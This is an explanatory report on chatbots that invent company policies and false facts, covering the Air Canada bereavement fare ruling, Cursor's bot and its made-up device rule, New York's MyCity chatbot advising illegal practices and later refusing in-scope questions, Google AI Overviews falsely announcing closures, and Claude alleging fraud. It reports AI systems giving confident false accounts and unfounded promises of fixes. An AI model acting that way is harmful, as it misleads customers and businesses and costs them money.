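# Invented policies and confident false answers from chatbots that consumers treat as authorities

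## What does it mean for a chatbot to invent a policy?

A chatbot invents a policy when it attributes to a company or public body a rule that the organization never made. Suppose a shopper asks the chatbot on a shop's website how long she has to return boots she bought in a sale. The chatbot replies that she can return sale items within 45 days of delivery for a full refund if she has not worn them. The shop actually allows 14 days for sale items and gives only store credit. She cannot tell from the wording of the reply that it is wrong. She posts the boots on day 30, and the shop refuses the refund.

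She was using a company chatbot, which a business runs on its own site or support channel to answer its customers. She could also have asked a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, or the AI Overview above Google's search results. General assistants answer questions about any business.

General assistants have a very large public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counted 1.2 billion weekly users in total in late September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Sacra, an investor research site, reports that on 2 November OpenAI's consumer product lead gave the same figure for ChatGPT itself. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The weekly and monthly counts are not directly comparable,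 and the Gemini figure leaves out people who only see AI Overviews on search pages. Not all of these users have the strongest models. Rijo adds that free Gemini accounts lost the Flash and Pro models on 9 October and now have only Flash-Lite.

None of these counts measures how many people ask about refunds or fares. The nearest figure comes from a survey by Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to retailers and so has a commercial interest in the result. Half of the consumers surveyed use tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to help draft return or refund claims, according to Digital Transactions' *Consumers Are Tasking AI To Help With Returns* (2026). Drafting a claim is different from asking what the rule is, though it is hard to draft one without some idea of the rule. Even if only one ChatGPT user in a hundred asked about a shop's rules once a week, that would be 12 million questions a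 week.

### How a model answers, with and without documents

Both kinds of chatbot run on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text which words are likely to follow others. Given a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats until the answer is complete. On its own, it can't look up the shop's policy. Whatever its training text contained about the boot shop remains only as small adjustments to billions of numbers, which also encode every other returns page in that text. If the shop's terms appeared often, the most likely continuation may well be the true one. If they appeared once or never, the model can still use the general pattern of a returns policy (a number of days, a condition about wear, something about receipts) to produce a fluent one.

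Many chatbots therefore use retrieval to give the model documents to answer from. When a user asks a question, software searches the company's help pages or the open web, selects a few passages and places them in the model's input with the question. The model then writes its answer as before.

An AI Overview generates an original answer instead of repeating what the search found, as AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* explains to its older American readers. Chirag Shah, who teaches at the University of Washington, warns there that such an answer can sound right and still be wrong. An answer can be wrong because the search returned the wrong page, because the right page was false or out of date, or because the model departed from an accurate page. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a constructed example of the third problem. A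 user asks for the capital of Freedonia. The search returns an encyclopedia entry saying that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital, but the model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast.

A chatbot can also abstain, which means saying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person instead of answering. The boot buyer would have lost a few minutes. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for false output from language models, that abstaining keeps unsupported statements out of the answer but doesn't supply the knowledge the model lacked, as retrieval does.

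### Five ways to arrive at 45 days

The shopper sees one wrong number. It could have any of five histories.

- A rule that never existed: the shop has never offered 45 days on anything, and the model filled in a figure that suited the sentence.
- A rule that was once true: the shop did offer 45 days until last spring, and the old page is still in the training data or the search index.
- A rule that holds elsewhere: 45 days is what the chain's Canadian branch allows, or what this branch allows on full-price boots.
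- A fact about a different business of the same name: two unrelated shops share a name, and the other one gives 45 days.
- A claim copied from a bad source: a coupon site got the number wrong and the chatbot passed it on.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested several leading chatbots for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. It asked them the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current. Where rules differ between the four nations of the United Kingdom, several chatbots presented one nation's rule as if it applied everywhere. The questions covered topics such as voter ID and asylum support, so the test shows that chatbots make these two errors about public rules, but it doesn't measure how often they make them about shops' policies.

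There are individual cases of copied claims. Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number*, a digest of a Washington Post report, reports that a man searched for a cruise line's customer service number, called the one in Google's AI Overview, and gave his card details to an impostor. The evidence for mixed-up businesses is thinner. Android Authority relays a Reddit user's complaint that an AI Overview was sending one company's customers to a client of his. This is a single anecdote, and it is unclear whether the two companies had similar names.

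The right remedy depends on where the false answer came from. Declining to answer suits the rule that never existed, because the model had nothing to go on. It does little against an old page or a bad coupon site, where the model has text that supports the answer. Retrieving the shop's own current terms would deal with both of those problems, but it would help with the Canadian rule only if the software can tell which branch the shopper bought from.

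### Where the word "hallucination" fits

These errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning statements that a language model presents as fact but that are false or unsupported by its sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a similarly broad sense, for "plausible falsehoods". Used this broadly, the term covers every item on the list.

Liu and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it had the much narrower meaning of a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers studying automatic summaries then applied it to any statement that the source document did not support, even if it was true. The word later came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong.

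Bang and colleagues want to keep "hallucination" close to its older sense. They compare a model's output with its training data and the text in its input, and treat correctness about the world as a separate matter, factuality. Under this distinction, a false answer is not always a hallucination. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and a user asks it, late in 2024, about the latest Summer Olympics. If the model answers Tokyo, it is wrong, because Paris had since held the Games, but the answer agrees with the training data and so is not a hallucination. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true of the world but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. Researchers still use this distinction. *How Do Uncertainty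 Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), for example, adopts it for its experiments.

On a strict reading, "hallucination" clearly fits little besides a rule that never existed. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *Courts to Companies* (2026), prefers "confabulation" for that case, where a system lacks the answer and fills the gap with something plausible. Bang and colleagues exempt anything that some part of the training data supports, so an outdated rule is not a hallucination if the old terms were in that data, and neither is a claim copied from a bad source there. Kalai and colleagues list such copying separately from guesswork, under the old programmers' label "garbage in, garbage out".

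The Canadian rule and the namesake shop are harder to classify, because the 45 days have a source but nothing supports applying them to this shopper. If the model confused two shops on its own, "hallucination" seems fair. If the search returned the wrong shop's page and the model reported it accurately, the fault lies with the search. An outdated answer becomes a hallucination again if retrieval has put the current returns page in the model's input and the model still gives last year's number, because the answer then contradicts the input.

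Liu and colleagues propose a way around this disagreement. Anyone measuring hallucinations must first name a reference that settles what is true, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Any claim that is false against that reference then counts as a hallucination. If the reference is the shop's current terms, the 45-day claim is a hallucination in all five histories. But a chatbot that repeats a scammer's phone number from a retrieved page has not hallucinated if the retrieved documents are the reference. A vendor's claim that its chatbot hallucinates in 1% of answers may therefore mean only that 1% of answers depart from the chatbot's documents, which may themselves be wrong.

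### Why policies are a special kind of fact

Language models get a great deal right that wasn't in their training text, because much of language, including most spelling, follows patterns. But a shop's return window is something a person chose, so a model can't work out from general knowledge that boots bought on sale must be returned within 14 days.

Kalai and colleagues call facts like this arbitrary, and their standard example is a birthday. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Models seldom err on facts that their training text repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday, so a chatbot ought to be less likely to misstate a giant retailer's best-known policy than a small shop's exception for sale items.

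Policies are harder for a model to get right than birthdays in one respect, because they change. Even if a model reproduces a business's terms perfectly, its answer becomes wrong as soon as the business rewrites them. An answer that is broadly right can also cost a shopper the whole refund if it gets one detail wrong, such as whether the return period starts at purchase or delivery, whether she gets cash or credit, or who pays the postage. Because so many shops have similar rules, a wrong answer about one shop usually sounds reasonable enough to act on.

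A business can make an invented policy true for a customer by honouring it, which nobody can do with a false birthday. So a dispute over an invented policy is partly about what the rule was and partly about whether the business should honour what the chatbot told the customer.

### Speaking for the owner, speaking about a stranger

Much depends on whose chatbot gave the answer. A company's chatbot speaks for the company, which chose to put it on its site, so customers have decent grounds for believing it. An invented policy that arrives through the company's own support channel "looks like the real thing", as PYMNTS puts it. The company is also well placed to correct the error, since it knows the real rule and can rewrite the help page or switch the chatbot off. It is also an obvious party to hold responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false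 account of a bereavement fare.

When a general assistant answers a question about a shop, the shop did not write the answer and may first learn of it when a customer arrives and repeats it. Motor1's *AutoZone Worker Claims Product Is Sold Out* collects online comments from people who say this has happened to them. One describes a customer who wanted an out-of-print book and insisted that it was in stock, citing the AI Overview, which the customer called "a lot smarter than you and I". These anonymous anecdotes show what the situation looks like, but little more. The customer is trusting the assistant's general reputation. Links to sources may add to that trust, and Shah told AARP that they can make matters worse by lending "a false sense of validity".

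A wrong answer is also harder to correct, because only the company that runs the chatbot can edit it, and that company doesn't know the shop's rule. Android Authority notes that Google told the Washington Post it had acted against certain scam numbers in its AI Overviews, but this kind of fix comes only after somebody has noticed the problem.

It is harder to say who is liable here, because the shop made no promise and the assistant's maker didn't sell the boots. *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit*, from the New Zealand consumer organisation Consumer NZ, discusses a false assurance from Google's AI alongside the Air Canada ruling, under which a business is as responsible for its chatbot's statements as for a fixed page on its website. That principle plainly covers a company's own chatbot, but it is much less clear how it helps someone whom Google's AI has misled about another company's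 business.

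## What happened when companies' own chatbots misstated the rules?

The Canadian ruling on Air Canada's chatbot came from a small claim over two plane tickets. The case is unusually well documented because a tribunal examined the evidence and published its findings. Two later cases are also well documented. In 2024 reporters found New York City's chatbot for businesses misstating the city's laws, and auditors tested it again the following year. In 2025 the support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, gave a customer a rule that the company admitted it had never made.

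### Air Canada's bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Moffatt kept a screenshot of the reply, which Rivers (2024) quotes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. According to the reply, a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

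Contrary to its chatbot's reply, Air Canada did not accept claims after the journey. The airline stated this on a page titled "Bereavement travel", and the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to that page.

Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming the reduction afterwards. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight home. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before the flight home, so part of the claim may have been in time even under the airline's real rule. Rivers did not address this point.

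The error came to light because the airline would not pay. On 5 February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the screenshot. Three days later, a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The representative also said that Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 goodwill coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. Moffatt claimed $880 at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from the documents, without an oral hearing.

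### How the tribunal reasoned

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had not used the term. Negligent misrepresentation occurs when someone makes a false statement without taking the reasonable care they owe the listener, who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. Moffatt had to show that each of these elements was more likely than not true.

Air Canada clearly owed Moffatt, as its customer, a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. The inaccuracy was hardly in dispute, since the chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own page and the airline had already called the wording misleading.

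Air Canada defended the care it had taken by arguing that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable for much the same reason, since a customer has no way to know which part of the site is correct. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, which was consistent with Moffatt having asked about the discount before booking and then pursued it for months.

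Air Canada's broadest argument was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That well-known phrase is Rivers's summary of the argument, not a quotation from the airline. Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for all the information there. The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but it never produced the relevant part, so Rivers found that defence unproven. The ruling therefore leaves open whether such terms could protect a company that produces them.

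Rivers calculated the loss as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what bereavement fares would have cost. Air Canada was best placed to show the real fare but gave no figure, so Rivers inferred that it had no evidence of a different one and accepted the $380 that Moffatt had heard on the phone. Moffatt's calculation had left out taxes and airport charges, which would also have applied to the reduced tickets. Rivers added these and put the two reduced tickets at $979.48. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, so Rivers awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02.

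The decision contains two arithmetic errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The two ticket prices it lists add up to $1,640.36, and the reduced outbound ticket comes to $464.23, not the $474.23 that Rivers gives. Without these errors, the damages would have been $670.88.

The decision is strong evidence of what the chatbot displayed and what it cost one customer, but it is no evidence about language models, because nobody established what kind of software the chatbot was. Rivers noted that Air Canada had given no information on this, and described a chatbot only in general terms, as an automated system that responds to a person's input. Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many support chatbots served answers that employees had written in advance. A badly worded script would explain the reply as well as a language model would.

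Commentators later called the case an AI "hallucination". *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) classifies it as one, and *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports the same view from the head of a security company. Nothing in the decision supports the label, though it may be correct.

### Cursor's one-device rule

Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025, a customer who kept getting logged out when switching between computers wrote to Cursor's support address. An AI bot replied by email under the name "Sam". Fisher reports that the reply said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". In Goldman's version, the reply called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

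Cursor had no such policy, and subscribers were free to use it on several machines. According to eWeek, a technology news site, co-founder Michael Truell later explained that a change to how the company secured login sessions had caused the logouts. The bot had given a false reason for a real fault. A customer who tested the supposed rule by opening Cursor on a second machine might well have been logged out, and would have taken that as confirmation.

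The customer posted the reply on Reddit and said they were leaving. Others in the thread said they were cancelling too, including one who ran ten machines at once and did not want ten subscriptions. Commenters called the rule "asinine" and "terrible". In the comments Fisher quotes, no one questions whether the rule existed.

About three hours later, the company replied in the thread. Truell wrote, "We have no such policy", and blamed "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". By then, the story was spreading among programmers.

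Nobody outside the company knows what the episode cost. The evidence for cancellations comes from forum posts, and some of the people who said they were cancelling may have stayed once they read the correction. Fisher gives no estimate, and Cursor did not reply when Goldman asked for comment. eWeek reports that Cursor fixed the fault, refunded the affected users and began to label support replies written by AI. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, said at the time that users hate it when a machine poses as a human, and the label addresses that complaint. It does not help a customer tell a real rule from an invented one, though it may prompt some to check.

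The Cursor case is the clearest example of a rule that never existed, one of the five ways a wrong answer can arise. Cursor's admission also makes the case better supported than most press stories about chatbots, even though the original Reddit post is gone.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In the autumn of 2023, New York City added a chatbot to MyCity, its website for services to residents and businesses. The chatbot was built on Microsoft's Azure AI services to answer business owners' questions. The NYC Mayor's Office (2023) promised them "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". They were not shopping, but like Moffatt, they were asking an organization about its rules through a channel it had provided for that purpose.

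For The Markup's March 2024 investigation, *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, reporters asked the chatbot questions a small business owner might have. A housing specialist at Legal Services NYC, a legal aid organization, ran further tests and got the answer about lockouts shown below.

| Question | The chatbot's answer | The actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
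| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a landlord lock a tenant out? | Yes | No, once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under federal rules |

The chatbot's answers varied. One reporter got the right answer about vouchers at some point, but when ten members of The Markup's staff each asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A few days after the investigation appeared, Offenhartz (2024) reported more examples for the Associated Press in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. The chatbot wrongly indicated that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat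 bites in it, after assessing the damage and informing the customers.

The tests prove that the chatbot gave false answers, but it is unclear what business owners did with those answers or whether they caused any damage. The head of a trade association for restaurants and bars told The Markup that one owner had alerted him to errors. But The Markup found no one who had broken the law on the chatbot's advice.

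The city kept the chatbot online. Its technology office told Engadget (2024) that the site clearly marked the tool as a pilot, advised users to check the answers against the links provided, and had given thousands of people accurate answers. In The Markup's tests, however, the links were often missing. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some answers were wrong and said this was how you develop new technology. One of his advisers compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that also made errors at first.

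After the first report, the city rewrote the warning on the page. The old warning said the chatbot might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new one described the chatbot as a beta product and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024). When a reporter then asked the chatbot, "Can I use this bot for professional business advice?", it answered yes.

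Telling users to double-check is close to the defence that had just failed for Air Canada. The city had put a warning on its page, however, while Rivers mentions none on the airline's. At a panel discussion that March, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, brought up the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government".

The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years, and in March 2025 the city extended it to government services in general. Examples in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) suggest that by then it had developed a different fault, often declining to answer questions it should have been able to handle. When auditors asked about disposing of business waste, it apologized that its knowledge was limited to city government topics. When they asked again, it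 gave a detailed answer. Rearranging a few words in a question about summer camps, or typing "nyc" for "NYC", could determine whether it answered at all. In one set of 48 questions on topics it was meant to cover, it failed to answer 23.

The city may have caused this itself. The Markup noticed that, after its reports, officials appeared to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. If so, the restriction was poorly targeted, because it stopped the chatbot from giving some false answers but also from saying when rubbish is collected.

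The city and the auditors disagreed about how accurate the chatbot was. The technology office put accuracy above 95%, with almost no hallucinations. The auditors objected that the office had calculated the rate from the number of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions asked, and had left out answers it had marked as having "room for improvement". Using the number of questions, the auditors calculated an accuracy of between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. That range still relied on the city's grading, which the auditors did not trust. The city's report for that month recorded no inconsistent answers, but the auditors had found several themselves.

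Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the project. A member of his transition team had read the reporting and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026 Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended. The city has kept other AI tools. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) mentions one in the city's 311 helpline app that matches a resident's photograph to the right service request.

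### How such errors become public

All three organizations had access to the correct rule. Air Canada's was on a linked page, Cursor's staff knew theirs, and New York's was in the city's laws. None of the organizations was the first to disclose its error. Customer complaints revealed the errors at Air Canada and Cursor, and reporters revealed New York's.

Moffatt had to be persistent to get the Air Canada error on the public record. Without Moffatt's screenshot, the case might have been one person's word against an airline's. The dispute lasted 15 months from the first question to the decision, over a sum that many people would have written off. If Moffatt had accepted the $200 coupon and dropped the matter, there would have been no decision. Global News' *Air Canada must pay B.C. man hundreds for chatbot error* (2024) appeared the day after the ruling, more than a year after the chatbot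 gave its answer. The airline's promise to update the chatbot suggests that other passengers could have received the same reply, but Rivers had no reason to ask how many did.

Cursor's customers were programmers who use the same forums, and the fault that prompted the question was affecting many of them at once. A small shop's customers seldom have a shared forum. Most errors probably look more like the one described in an undated post on the social media server of Panic, a software company. The writer had asked WordPress, which makes website software, how to change the look of email newsletters. Its support bot named two settings, which the writer searched for until a later reply from support confirmed that they did not exist. The writer lost some time and was annoyed, but nobody takes a loss that small to a tribunal. Other cases have reached print through a single forum post. *The Bot Gave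 Away the Store*, a legal article, discusses one in which a customer talked a shop's chatbot into an 80% discount.

Judging by the Cursor case, databases of AI failures add little to press coverage. The AI Incident Database's entry on Cursor, *Incident 1039*, rests on three press reports. It dates the incident to 19 April 2025, the day Goldman's article appeared, although Goldman places the events earlier that week. The database also accepts accounts of similar incidents that no newspaper has covered, but the Cursor entry shows none.

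Whom an error favours also affects how likely it is to be discovered. When a chatbot promises too much, as Air Canada's did, the customer finds out when they try to collect. When it wrongly tells a customer that a refund is not available, the customer may give up, and neither side learns of the mistake. Errors that favour the company are therefore probably underrepresented in the public record.

A company could search its chat logs for false answers, but user ratings are a poor substitute for that search. In July and August 2025, people asked the MyCity chatbot more than 2,200 questions and rated only 70 of the answers, or about 3%. Of those ratings, 50 were negative. The city told the auditors that about 2.25% of all responses received negative feedback, which counted everyone who left no rating as satisfied. The auditors rejected that reading, since people may leave no rating for many reasons,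 including that they believed a false answer and saw nothing to complain about.

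## What happens when a general assistant speaks for a business it does not belong to?

Air Canada, Cursor and New York City could each correct their own chatbot, but a restaurant cannot correct ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews. Its staff still have to deal with customers who believe a false price or closing date.

### Specials that a pizzeria never offered

In 2025, customers of Stefanina's, a pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, began calling and coming in to ask for specials they had found in Google's AI Overviews. The staff had never heard of them. PMQ's *Family-Owned Pizzeria Beleaguered With Angry Customers When Google AI Goes Rogue*, an article in the pizza trade press, mentions at least two such deals. One was a large pizza for the price of a small one, according to First Alert 4's *Please do not use Google AI to find out our specials* (2025), a local television report. Eva Gannon, who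 manages the family-owned restaurant, said some menu items in the overviews were also wrong.

Some customers got angry when Gannon refused them the deals. The restaurant said in a public post that people were yelling at its employees and that it would "not honor the Google AI specials". It asked customers to check its website or Facebook page instead.

In another television interview, Gannon described a customer who asked for a special she didn't recognize. She wanted to check with the other managers in case she had missed something. The customer tried to show her the offer on his phone but couldn't find it again, because the same search now gave a different answer. He may well have been telling the truth, but he couldn't prove it, and the restaurant had no way to look up what he had seen.

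It is unclear where the deals came from. Google did not respond to First Alert 4. Jonathan Hanahan, a Washington University professor who teaches about AI, told the station that the wording of a request can skew the result, since the tool "will sometimes take liberties to get you what you're looking for". Someone who searches for a restaurant's specials assumes that it has some, and models tend to answer as if such assumptions were true. But Hanahan was speaking about AI tools in general, and an old promotion or another pizzeria's offer could also have led to the false answer.

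### Closures that never happened

The cause is much clearer in the case of Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, a village in Ontario. In July 2026, customers started asking staff whether the restaurant was closing. The owner, Amanda Herrfort, said in CTV News' *Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant not closing despite AI rumours* that she had never discussed closing with anyone. On 18 July, someone sent her a screenshot of an AI-generated Google result that gave 31 July as the closing date.

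A bakery called Anna Mae's, in Illinois, had just announced that it was closing. CBC News' *Owner of Ontario bakery 'panicked'* (2026) reports that Google's AI confused it with an Ontario bakery of the same name. This namesake error is also on the list of ways a chatbot can get a return period wrong.

Google told CTV News that problems can arise when there is "an absence of high quality information on the web" about a topic. That explanation doesn't fit this case well, because the Illinois announcement was genuine and Herrfort found nothing wrong when she looked up her restaurant's name and website. The web may have lacked a statement that the Millbank restaurant was staying open, but few businesses would think to publish one before a rumour starts.

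Customers emailed, phoned and came in to ask about the closure, according to *Google AI Overview forces Anna Mae's Bakery to deny fake July 31* (2026), an article from the marketing news site PPC Land, which draws on the CBC's interview with Herrfort. Staff had a chance to correct these people. But the restaurant also relies on tourists, and PPC Land argues that someone planning a drive from Toronto would simply choose somewhere else. That seems likely, but the restaurant can't count any customers it lost this way.

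Weitzenkamp (2026), in *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed*, reports on the Viridian Bookshop, which Chanel Bush opened in Willoughby, near Cleveland, in October 2025. In mid-July 2026 a customer told Bush that the shop was supposed to have closed for good. A few weeks earlier, the customer had searched for bookshops in the area, read in an AI Overview that Viridian had permanently closed, and stayed away. Bush ran the search and got the same answer, along with an address a few doors from her own. The wrong address might point to a mix-up with a neighbouring business, though that is a guess.

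Weitzenkamp also attributes a recent fall in the shop's sales to the overview. The evidence for this is weaker than for the lost visit, because sales at a shop in its first year can fall for many reasons and the article gives no figures. Still, the error had been at the top of the search results for Bush's shop for weeks before anyone told her.

Esin, a restaurant in Danville, California, had similar trouble in November 2026. Diners began asking its owner, Curtis deCarion, why it was closing. It was not, and the claim had come from Gemini, according to Novinky.cz's *AI asistent tvrdil, že restaurace končí. Majitel si nápravu sjednal sám*. This is a second-hand account from a Czech news site, so it deserves less weight than the local reporting on Anna Mae's and Viridian.

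Such errors affect more than small places that serve the public. On 10 July 2026, an AI summary at the top of Google's results falsely stated that Iwate Sen'i, a Japanese textile wholesaler, had ceased trading and entered court-ordered liquidation. it-daily's *Google's AI falsely declares Japanese company bankrupt* puts the company's workforce at about 90 people and its annual revenue at about $12 million. A supplier who believes such a claim might refuse to deliver on credit, which could do real harm to a solvent company.

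### Trying to correct the answer

Herrfort tried to correct the error by telling Google's AI search that she owned the restaurant, that it was not closing, and that Google seemed to have confused it with the one in Illinois. The chatbot replied that it could see how this might be "detrimental" and promised a fix. The search results later appeared correct.

PPC Land credits Herrfort's message with the correction, but the order of events doesn't prove it. She was also running an online campaign against the rumour, and journalists were questioning Google. Either could have led to the change, as could a routine update of the search index. The chatbot's promise that Google would fix the error is poor evidence that anyone there had received a report. A language model can apologise and promise a fix whether or not a procedure for making one exists, so the promise may itself have been an invented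 policy.

Bush argued with Google's chatbot for weeks. It would correct its answer and then go back to "permanently closed", and it once told her that the bookshop had never existed. It named a different source each time she asked. It also told her that it was a language generator, not a search engine, and was built to give any answer rather than a correct one. A chatbot's account of how it works is no more reliable than its other answers, though Bush found this one revealing.

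She then posted about the problem and asked the public for help. Her followers wrote reviews, argued with the chatbots and bought books to make up for lost sales. They also turned on location tracking on their phones while they shopped, hoping Google's data would show that there were people in the shop. The chatbots' answers were still inconsistent in early September, when Weitzenkamp published the article.

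Bush already had control of her Google Business Profile, where an owner can enter a shop's description and other details, but this did not prevent the error. PPC Land notes that search marketers have reported wrong phone numbers in AI Overviews even when the business's profile had the right one. Since 2026 Google has also let website owners withdraw their sites from AI Overviews, but this keeps out only what the owner has published. It would not have kept an announcement from Illinois out of an answer about Ontario, and it could make matters worse if the restaurant's own pages were the best evidence that it was open.

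Novinky.cz reports that DeCarion also had to arrange the correction himself. Google warned none of these owners. Herrfort found out only because someone sent her a screenshot, and Bush only because a customer happened to mention it.

### The customer at the counter

A customer standing inside can easily see that the assistant was wrong to say the shop was closed. False claims about stock and prices are harder to refute, because the customer has to decide whether to believe the employee or the assistant.

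Motor1 describes a TikTok video by Mya, who works at the American car parts chain AutoZone. She had told a customer that AutoZone didn't carry a certain product, and he left. A few minutes later he came back to tell her that AI said it did. A commenter who works in a paint department said that customers ask for colour names and numbers that ChatGPT made up. An employee who can't find the name in the catalogue doesn't know what to mix, though the customer may still have a particular colour in mind.

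These are social media anecdotes, mostly from people whose identity and employment nobody has checked. Even if they are true, they don't show who was right. Motor1 did not establish whether AutoZone carried the product. If it was available online or at another branch, the assistant could have been right about the chain and Mya about her shop.

In a second article, Motor1's *Man Asks Autozone Worker A Question. The Worker Recommends Lucas*, an AutoZone employee called Antonio describes a customer who wanted something to make his petrol last longer and pointed at a bottle of Lucas, a fuel additive. Despite the headline, Antonio had not recommended it. He told the man that the additive didn't work like that, and the man took out his phone to ask ChatGPT, but the phone was dead. Because ChatGPT never answered, the story is evidence only that the customer wanted to consult it. Antonio later told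 Motor1 that he was no expert and that the additive could improve mileage somewhat, though he doubted it would help a new car.

Antonio also came closest to giving a figure. He said many customers come in with advice from ChatGPT and similar tools, and "most of the time" they end up returning something and the staff have to look up the right part. He then called it "a 50/50", which doesn't agree with his first estimate. Both estimates come from memory.

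Several people independently describe such arguments with similar details, so we can be reasonably confident that they happen, but the anecdotes don't show how often. Employees have no reason to make a video about a customer whose assistant named the right part, and a journalist looking for comments will pick the exasperated ones. Mya's video has 182,000 views, but that doesn't tell us how many people have had the same experience.

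They also suggest how the loss can pass to the customer. One commenter on Antonio's video no longer argues with people who quote ChatGPT, but sells them what they ask for and refuses the return if the part comes back damaged.

### Complaints that cite invented rights

People also use general assistants to find out what a business owes them when something goes wrong and to draft the complaint. The assistant may then invent a regulation rather than a company policy.

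Couch-Friedman is the ombudsman columnist at The Points Guy, a travel website, and tries to settle disputes between travellers and companies. In *Using AI to write complaint letters?* (2026), she describes a distinct change in the requests for help she receives. The letters now resemble aggressive legal briefs, with bulleted lists of evidence, and some cite laws and regulations that do not exist. Nearly all end with inflated demands for compensation, accusations of fraud and a hard deadline.

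In one of her cases, a passenger she calls Amanda L. bought a $25,000 ring from the jewellery shop on Royal Caribbean's ship Star of the Seas on the first night of a cruise. Amanda did not complain on board, but the evening she got home she began to think she had paid too much. She gave Anthropic's assistant Claude the shop's appraisal, a photograph of the ring and what she remembered the salespeople saying.

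Claude told Amanda that she had overpaid and that she was a victim of fraud and "predatory sales practices". Couch-Friedman blames this answer on how Amanda framed the question. When Amanda asked what to do, Claude advised her to dispute the charge with her credit card company at once. With the ring on the table in front of her, she phoned the company and repeated what Claude had told her. The company put the charge on hold that night while it investigated.

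Claude may have been right about the price, since shops on cruise ships are not known for low prices, though a photograph and the seller's appraisal are a poor basis for valuing a ring. Its serious mistake was to infer fraud from a high price. Couch-Friedman treats the receipt as a signed contract, which a buyer can't break just because she regrets the purchase, and says that such goods are typically non-returnable. To establish fraud, Amanda would have needed evidence that the shop had deceived her, and Claude had only her side of the conversations. An adviser who could question the salespeople, or who asked Amanda exactly what they had said that was false, might have given a different answer.

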